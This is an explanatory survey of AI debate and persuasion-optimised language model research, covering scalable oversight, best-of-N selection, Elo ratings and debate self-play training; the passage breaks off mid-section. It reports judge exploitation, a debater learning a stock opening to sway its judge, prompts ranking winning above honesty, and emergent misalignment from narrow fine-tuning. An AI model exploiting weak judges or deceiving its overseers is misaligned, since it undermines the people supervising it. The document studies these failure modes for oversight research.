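# What studies of trained debaters and persuasion-optimized language models measured

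## What can be measured when a model is optimized to persuade

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. The judge can be a person or a less capable AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models (the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots) could not yet argue well enough to be worth judging. Language models can now do so, and since 2023 several groups have built debaters from them. Related research has tuned models to shift people's opinions, often on politics.

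All of this work aims to make a model better at persuading an audience. It might also change the model in other ways, such as how it answers a plain question in a new conversation where it has nobody to persuade. Most of the usual measurements cannot detect such a change.

### The 2018 proposal

Developers commonly train a model by having people rate what it does. This works for tasks a person could do, and for many that a person can't do but can recognise as done well. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. The method fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, so they propose adding a second agent that is rewarded for pointing out the flaw. Its opponent may reply that the supposed flaw is harmless, and the critic may attack that reply, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

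In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues expected to train the agents by self-play, with copies of one model on both sides, as researchers had already done for Go.

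Their running example is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had thought of neither point can still follow the debate, because it covers only one of the many possible lines of argument about the two places, with each side choosing the reply most damaging to the other.

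An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives the idea some mathematical support. The analogy replaces the human with a judge that can run only fast (polynomial-time) computations. By checking single answers alone, this judge can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With a debate of polynomially many steps and perfect play on both sides, it can handle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. For example, in a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit, Alice claims a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests. Perfect play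 is a strong assumption, though, and in the original framework the honest side might need an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps.

With real judges, debate depends on a claim that no theorem establishes, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false claim consistent with all the surrounding facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier that saw six pixels of each image as the judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and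 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. When the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. The test was mild because debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their values.

The claim may not hold in general. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry about obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) raises the possibility that some positions are easier to defend whether or not they are true. Judges also make mistakes, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that learning through debate can be brittle when their feedback is noisy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans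 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report experiments in which debate helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker AI judges. The 2018 proposal acknowledges that training a powerful system to convince people sounds much like training it to deceive them.

In the original game, the debaters choose what to argue for. Their arguments serve to shape the opening answer during training, and afterward the user gets that answer without a debate. Many later experiments assigned sides instead. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, told each debater which of two answers to defend, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that earlier training studies assigned debaters a wrong answer half the time. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement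 for the judge to settle, but it also removes the opening answer that the user was supposed to receive.

### Prompting, selecting and retraining

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used all three common ways to make a model more persuasive, so their set-up can be used to distinguish the three.

Prompting means giving a model instructions without changing the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions, including one to tell stories, one to supply plenty of facts, and the plainest, which was only to be as persuasive as possible.

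In best-of-N selection, the model writes several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Here, a separate reward model, trained to predict how much a message will persuade its reader, picked from at least 12 candidates at each turn. The model that wrote the candidates needed no change.

Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Hackenburg and colleagues further trained open models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round of their study. Debate researchers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many arguments and an algorithm makes the kinds that win more likely.

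Only retraining can alter what the model says in a later, unrelated conversation. The persuasion prompt is gone when the chat ends, and so is the scorer, and whoever opens a new chat meets the same weights as before. That is why a best-of-N experiment, however strong its debaters, cannot show a lasting change in the model. (If someone later trains the model on the selected replies, that is retraining.)

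Training a model on a narrow task can sometimes change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also reports that stopping the training earlier removed the effect with little loss of performance on the task, although Betley and colleagues had doubted this would work. Retraining a model for persuasion could therefore change its answers on other subjects, so researchers need to test for such changes.

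### Six measures

| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer | How good is the model at winning over this judge? |
| Judge accuracy | Share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer after the arguments | Does the judge end up right? |
| Proposal accuracy | Share of questions on which the answer a debater itself puts forward at the start is correct | Does the model open with a right answer when it may choose? |
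| Persuasive effect | Average opinion of people who met the model, minus that of a control group | How far does the model move its audience? |
| Accuracy of claims | Share of checkable statements in the model's messages that are true | Are the facts it offers along the way correct? |
| Position outside the debate | The model's answer in a fresh conversation, with no assigned side and no one to persuade | What does the model answer when someone simply asks? |

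Researchers can compute win rate, and the Elo ratings derived from it, without an answer key, even for questions nobody can yet answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results. They measured judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, with one copy always defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. Judge accuracy therefore measures how well the judge could identify the right answer from the debate, rather than how much the model knows.

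Researchers can measure proposal accuracy only if the first debater chooses its own answer. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model solves a mathematics problem, a second copy attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges. The researchers compare the proposed answer with a reference answer but never use that comparison in debate training. They can therefore detect when reward and correctness diverge, as happens under judge exploitation, when a model wins approval through the judge's errors rather than better answers.

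Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasive effect by asking people how far they agreed with a political statement, on a percentage scale, and taking the difference in average opinion between those who had talked with a persuading model and those who had not. Many such statements have no correct answer, so this measure usually can't show whether opinions became more accurate. The accuracy of factual claims, which they also measured, is only a partial check on truth, because a persuader can use selected true facts to argue for a false conclusion. A model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and ratings above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

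A model's position outside the debate takes the most care to measure, because its answer can shift with the wording of the question. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a usable procedure in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies do not agree. "Belief" here means a consistent answer given without pressure, and implies no view about machine minds. To find out whether training changed the position, researchers have to ask the model the same questions before and after training. Studies rarely measure the position even once, though *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recorded models' positions before they debated.

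### Two debaters with the same transcripts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers train two debaters separately and test both on the same 100 two-choice questions. When assigned the same side of a question, the two models write identical arguments, both against a shared opponent and against copies of themselves. The judge gives the same verdict on the same text. The researchers then ask each model the 100 questions directly, in new conversations.

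| Invented result | Debater 1 | Debater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the shared opponent | 60% | 60% |
| Judge accuracy, copy against copy | 80% | 80% |
| Correct when asked directly | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

For any question, write *a* for the answer the debater must defend, *c* for the correct answer, *j* for the judge's pick and *d* for the model's direct answer. Then:

- win rate is how often *j* = *a*
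- judge accuracy is how often *j* = *c*
- direct accuracy is how often *d* = *c*

The direct answer *d* appears only in the last line. The judge's pick depends on the question, the two options and the transcript, which are the same for both debaters. Switching every direct answer Debater 2 gives to the other option would not change its win rate or judge accuracy. When asked directly, the two models disagree on at least 20 of the questions, and on as many as 40 if they never get the same question wrong.

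Real transcripts are unlikely to be identical, and they may contain traces of what a model would say if asked. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models were more convincing when they argued for the side they already favoured. But researchers would need to test for such traces, and they cannot calculate *d* from the other two figures.

Proposal accuracy would come closer. If each debater chose its own side, the two would probably start with different answers on many of those questions. But a model that has learned which mistakes a judge overlooks might propose a wrong answer during the game even if it would answer correctly outside it.

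A single round of direct questions cannot show which answers changed during training. Suppose the model that became Debater 1 also scored 90 before training. It may have kept all its answers the same, or it may have corrected its ten old errors and made ten new ones. Only comparing its answers to each question before and after training would distinguish the two cases.

### Assigned sides and sincere answers

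A debater told to defend the wrong answer says things it would not say if asked for its own view. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. The debater's statements might count as lies under this definition, since it wants the judge to pick its answer, but it does not pretend to speak for itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request is performative in this sense, and so is a case for an assigned side, since the judge knows that two debaters with opposite answers cannot both be right.

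This excuse justifies arguing for the conclusion better than it justifies inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues had software check debaters' quotations against the source text and told judges to trust only those that matched. The excuse also depends on the audience knowing about the arrangement. The judges knew, but a member of the public may have no idea that someone instructed the chatbot to push a policy.

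When a debater model later answers a question directly, its answer is a sincere assertion, because nobody has assigned it a side and the person asking will take the reply at face value. If Debater 2 gets 30 of these questions wrong, it misinforms its users on all 30, even if its debating was legitimate. That score alone doesn't show that it is lying. Training may have changed the answer it gives under every neutral wording, which Ren and colleagues would count as inaccuracy, or it may answer correctly in neutral settings and falsely under pressure, which they would count as lying.

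One result gives some reason to expect that openly assigning a model its side does less damage. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour broadly, but the change did not appear when users in the training data explicitly asked for the same code, for instance for teaching. A debate prompt that names the assigned side resembles this second version, while retraining a model on persuasive conversations with the instruction to persuade removed would be closer to the first. The comparison is only suggestive, since insecure code is very different from an argument about a story or a policy.

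## Debaters selected for persuasiveness without retraining

Much of the evidence on AI debate comes from studies that used prompts and best-of-N selection instead of retraining models to debate. Khan and colleagues used this approach in 2024, and several later studies borrowed parts of their set-up.

### A story the judge has not read

Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a story and withheld it from the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. The researchers chose science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds had. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

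Debates ran for three rounds, in which both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time after seeing the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Under an early set of instructions, a model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. Compared with ordinary debates, judge accuracy was lower when debaters argued without quotations and higher when they presented quotations without arguments. The results therefore depend heavily on evidence the judge can check, which many real disputes lack.

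Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

Best-of-N selection took place inside each round:

1. The debater writes N candidate arguments.
2. A scorer, GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, reads each candidate next to the same dummy reply, in which the opponent merely insists on being right.
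3. The candidate's score is the probability the scorer gives to the debater's answer.
4. The candidate with the highest score goes into the debate.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement, in which a model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. With a similar number of model calls, best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than critique-and-refinement did, though its gains levelled off at around 16 candidates.

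Developers had trained these models to be honest, and a debater arguing for the wrong answer sometimes conceded. Concessions inflate judge accuracy by revealing the right answer, so Khan and colleagues tuned their prompts for persuasiveness instead. The prompts instructed consultants to put winning ahead of absolute honesty.

### From win rates to Elo ratings

To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 of them, which they made from four models by varying the kind and amount of selection. They then fitted one Elo rating per debater to the results. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the formula predicts:

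win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Ratings are relative to a baseline of Claude 2.1 without selection, which is set at 0. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, so its predicted win rate against that baseline is 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60, the gap is 201 points and the predicted win rate is 76%.

A rating summarizes many matches, so it won't exactly predict the result of each one. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had a rating of 79, which predicts a 61% win rate against the same model without selection. In their match, it won 60% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo judging, but 55% with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging the same transcripts. Ratings may be even less predictive of results with human judges. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 were 139 points apart, yet human judges reached very similar accuracy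 with both.

### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 on the debating side, judges picked the correct answer this often:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With two options, 48% is no better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it answered the questions with access to the story. Khan and colleagues used that figure as a ceiling for the judge's accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was also their strongest debater, so the figure also measures how often that debater answered correctly when it wasn't debating.

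In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which contributed to the error. In 74% of the errors in consultancy, the judge failed to draw out evidence that a consultant defending the wrong answer had omitted.

The researchers then had each tournament debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's Elo rating. Selection helped debaters on both sides, but it helped those arguing for the correct answer more. With consultants, judge accuracy fell as their win rate rose. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones, including through deception. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the passage a consultant would have left out.

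The upward trend for debaters held with three model judges. It was weaker when GPT-4-Base, a different model from the judge, selected the arguments.

Selecting directly for accuracy might also produce accurate verdicts. Reedi's 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, compared this with selecting for persuasiveness on the same reading task. Reedi selected prompts instead of individual arguments, starting with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Over 20 generations, Reedi ranked the prompts by their debate results, dropped the weaker half of most styles, and had a language model write variations on the rest. One version rewarded a prompt for winning, and the other rewarded both opposing prompts whenever the judge picked the correct answer.

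Prompts selected for persuasion lost less performance on new questions than prompts selected for truth. Their gap between old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller, and they did as well or better on the new ones. Some runs used as few as three questions for selection, which makes it easy for prompts to fit those questions and little else. The winning prompts were not necessarily honest, and in one run the deceptive style overtook the rational one in the last two generations.

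### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues also tried debate on ten benchmarks without a hidden text, with the same model as debater and judge. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than a single model working alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of task much more widely in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study that changed no weights and is separate from Kenton's later study of debate training. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of equal or lower ability judged.

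Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But consultancy is a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone, and the results were mixed. On tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all the judges did better reading the text than with debate. On written questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. On the image questions, the difference was not significant.

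Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

In best-of-N, the debater model wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. This seemed to raise its Elo rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Across debater models, judges were somewhat more accurate with higher-rated debaters on the hidden-text tasks, but their accuracy differed little on the other tasks. The ratings are not comparable with those of Khan and colleagues, because Kenton and colleagues divided the rating difference by 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula. A 100-point lead predicts a 61% win rate with 500 and 64% with 400.

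The researchers also looked at debaters arguing for the answer they would have chosen themselves. They asked the debater model each question directly, with the text if there was one, and then selected the existing transcripts in which its assigned side matched its direct answer. The direct answers were correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of image questions. In consultancy, the judge accepted the model's chosen answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones somewhat less often.

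Kenton and colleagues therefore had a position from outside the debate for each question, which they used to sort transcripts. A single answer is a rougher measure of that position than answers to repeated neutral questions would be.

### Selecting solutions and critiques together

The selection methods above score an argument without working out how an opponent would answer it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published a more thorough method in 2026, which its researchers call nested best-of-N. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to an open-ended problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as judge. The method works as follows:

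1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, which makes 2,500 pairs.
3. The judge reads each pair and answers whether the solution is correct. Its probability of saying yes, relative to no, is the pair's score.
4. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get if the critic always used the most damaging of *m* randomly drawn critiques.
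5. Using those averages, they calculate how likely each solution is to come out on top when the proposer picks the best of *n* randomly drawn solutions.
6. They add up these probabilities for the solutions that are actually correct. The total is the proposal accuracy.

The fourth and fifth steps need no further sampling. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) and *n* are drawn with replacement, the solution with rank *r* wins when all draws have rank *r* or lower and at least one has rank *r*. This happens with probability (*r*/N)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/N)^*n*. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of winning when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers can therefore increase the pressure on the proposer by raising *n* and on the critic by raising *m*, and observe the effect of each.

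The first experiments had no critic, so the proposer only had to convince the judge. On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, raising *n* from 1 to 20 made the judge more favourable to the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. This judge exploitation appeared without any training. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same kind of selection raised proposal accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The danger of selecting answers for their appeal to a weak judge therefore depends on the task.

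Adding a critic removed the decline on the programming problems, even with no selection among its critiques. The proposer's win rate fell and its accuracy rose. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave the proposer more room to think. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on proofs.

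Selecting stronger critiques made no reliable difference to proposal accuracy. A better critic could still be useful, because the main analysis covered only 28 problems and the uncertainty grew as selection became stricter. Even when *m* is 1, the fourth step averages the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution, which already cancels out much of the judge's noise. Similarly, in a follow-up analysis posted beneath the article, averaging over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, and picking the most damaging one added little in most settings.

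On half of the programming problems, selection among critiques did help, because the selected critic was better at finding an input on which the solution failed. But in one published example, the critique that led the judge to reject an incorrect solution relied on a miscalculation. The problem asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single sample in the problem statement. A weak critique tested the formula on three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. It miscalculated the true answer as 6 and found that the formula agreed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the same case but calculated the true answer as 4, and the judge's score dropped to zero. The true answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach an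 end and an average of four more to reach the other.

The programming proposer's instructions are to write a working program, with no mention of a judge or an opponent. The 50 solutions before selection are therefore very close to what the model would produce if a user asked for a program, and selection only changes which one is used as the proposal.

### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. The Arcadia critic, by contrast, had to attack every solution, including correct ones. The proposer and critic then exchange speeches, and a weaker judge rules on the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its own solution and there is no critic.

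The critic reasons step by step and commits to "agree" or "disagree" before either side makes a speech. Elasky and colleagues compared these verdicts with the truth to measure how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and used the result to explain when debate helps. Each verdict is a direct answer from a model with no assigned side, so it is close to a position outside the debate. But it judges someone else's solution and begins the critic's part in the debate, so the critic may already be writing for an audience. The researchers separately had each debater solve the problems alone to measure how difficult they were.

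They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The measure penalizes a judge that always says yes. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. An updated account, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems to the original programming and logic tasks:

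| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer argues | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
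| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as an improvement over the one-sided condition in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are the weaker Qwen pair on both tasks and gpt-oss on code. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. But in the gpt-oss row for mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so debate there only avoided the harm done by a one-sided argument.

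The original paper's explanation is that a pairing gains only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions failed in the two pairings that gained nothing, so the data cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

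Judges also seem to have done less checking than the explanation suggests. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop probably occurs because the critic makes its mistakes on harder problems. Still, the researchers concede that much of the judging looks like rubber-stamping. If so, debate helps here mainly because the judge adopts the verdict of a better classifier.

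A commenter on the updated account objected that macro-F1 can favour debate simply because judges answer "no" more often in debates, and that a critic that is free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five rows, and agreed that their format is not adversarial. Their result is therefore good evidence that a second opinion helps some judges, but weaker evidence for the adversarial debate that Irving and colleagues proposed.

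### Judges who start out wrong

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested judges on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

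Across the human experiments, which had 507 participants, debate raised the accuracy of single judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no gain. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These figures are far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found, perhaps because the debaters had no verified quotations and many judges started from a false belief.

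The weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In the experiments that did not give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. An AI judge that starts out mostly right has less room to improve through debate than a misinformed person does, and its accuracy can still drop substantially.

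Carro and colleagues asked the judges, but not the debaters, the same question before and after the debate. The researchers feared that models trained to be truthful would drift toward a shared position, so they told the debaters to keep to a fixed general stance.

### Does selection stand in for training?

Khan and colleagues took their results as a sign that training models to win debates might produce more truthful answers. That inference depends on how closely best-of-N resembles reinforcement learning. Valentine, a co-author, argued in an online discussion that best-of-N with the judge as scorer reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, although real training could apply much more optimization pressure. Kenton and colleagues also treated best-of-N as a proxy for reinforcement learning, so they read their flat best-of-4 result as a mildly negative sign for debate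 training.

Arcadia Alignment makes the most detailed case for using selection as a proxy for training. Selection moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one training step would, and in some settings it was strong enough to produce judge exploitation. Its researchers also cite earlier work on reward models by Gao and colleagues, in which accuracy followed a similar curve under selection and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning moved further along it. They caution that the relationship between the two methods is less simple with two players.

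Even so, best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model already writes. Suppose one argument in a million contains a trick that always fools the judge. With best-of-16, the trick will appear in at most 16 selected arguments per million, because it must first be among the 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning can reward the trick each time it appears, until the model uses it routinely. Training on one question also changes how the model argues on later ones, which selection does not do. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot show whether a proposer would learn a trick that works on every question.

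Selection may approximate training well enough to predict win rates or judge accuracy, but not to predict a model's answers outside the debate, because selection doesn't change the model's weights. The direct answers that Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues collected show their models' existing positions, and asking again after the debates could not have revealed a lasting change.

Khan and colleagues did retrain one debater, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by people who had won debates. This raised its Elo rating, though it stayed below Claude 2.0's. They tested the retrained model only in debates, so they didn't measure whether its answers to ordinary questions also changed.

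## Debaters trained to argue assigned answers

Khan and colleagues retrained a debater to copy arguments from people who had won. Two other groups instead rewarded a model for winning and updated its weights as it argued against copies of itself. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described the first attempt, at the AI company Anthropic. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), at New York University, described the second in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Both groups told the debater which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. Their models, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 3, are now several generations old, and later training studies let the model propose its own answer.

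### Self-play at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan used the same kind of hidden-text reading task as Khan and colleagues. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 filled every role. Radhakrishnan trained them on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500.

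The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next word. Write ℓ_A and ℓ_B for the judge's logits on the letters A and B. Then:

- the argument for A earns ℓ_A − ℓ_B
- the argument for B earns ℓ_B − ℓ_A

The two rewards sum to zero. If the judge gives A a probability of *p* and B the rest, then ℓ_A − ℓ_B equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds on A. When *p* is 1/2, both sides receive a reward of zero.

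In one published debate, the question is where a character called Dan took another, Blote, in a flying machine. One debater argues for a time machine factory and the other for a prison, which is the correct answer. The first debater quotes Dan finding a firm called "Time, Incorporated" in a directory. The second quotes Dan saying "This is where they do time" as the machine passes through a barred door. The software that checked quotations failed to match the prison quotation to the story and marked it as unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

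Suppose the judge then gives the factory a probability of 75% (an invented figure). The odds are 3 to 1, and ln 3 is about 1.10, so the argument for the factory gets a reward of +1.10 and the argument for the prison gets −1.10. Training then makes the model more likely to write arguments like the first when it is assigned the factory, and less likely to write arguments like the second when it is assigned the prison. Both changes go into the same weights, because one model wrote both arguments. The debater's reward doesn't depend on the answer key, so in this case training reinforces the argument for the factory, which is the wrong answer.

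Radhakrishnan also added a score from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a piece of text, but in further experiments the debater did about as well without it.

In the first version of the training, only the debater learned, and it soon found a stock opening that the judge favored. In a reply to a reader, Radhakrishnan recalls that the model would begin its argument for a wrong answer by granting that the right one might appear correct "at first glance". Training the judge at the same time, by showing it the correct answers, removed the problem. The reply gives no counts, but it suggests that the debater could often tell which of its assigned answers were wrong without being told, provided it used this opening only for those. In that case, a judge shown the correct answers could learn to treat the phrase as evidence that the debater's answer was wrong.

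### A better judge, not better debates

The debater's Elo rating rose with training, and selecting its best arguments raised the rating further. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who worked on the project, puts the gain at about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of that size predicts a 64% win rate against the untrained debater.

Judge accuracy also rose. Radhakrishnan compared the judge with a "blind" one that learned from the same training questions but saw only the question and the two answers:

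| Training steps | Judge that read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did much better than chance, so it must have been able to infer some answers from the wording of the questions. The judge that saw the arguments was more accurate by about 6 percentage points at the start and about 11 at the end. Since the blind judge did not improve on new questions, the judge that saw the arguments probably learned something about weighing them and not just which answers tend to be right.

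But each figure in the table pools debaters of every strength. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% came after the judge was trained, and that training did use the answer key. When Radhakrishnan compared weak and strong debaters, each arguing against a copy of itself, judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' Elo rating. But when the debaters were unequal, the judge was much less accurate if the stronger one defended the wrong answer, although 50 steps of training made the judge more resistant.

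Bowman finds the results encouraging because the whole system produced more true answers even as the debater defending the wrong side became more effective. That describes the system fairly, but these data give little reason to credit the debater's training for the improvement. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show the expected link.

### Turning debates into training pairs

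Arnesen and colleagues also hid the story from the judge, but they used a model that anyone could download and gave the debaters a second turn to reply. They froze the judge while the debaters trained, so any gain in judge accuracy would have to come from the debaters.

The model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, adapted to read long texts. Without debate training, it wrote like a school debater, opening with "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge" and including no quotations. Arnesen and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate 2,574 speeches. Most were by the strongest GPT-4-Turbo debater from Khan and colleagues' study, and the rest were by human debaters. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples to help the model retain its other abilities.

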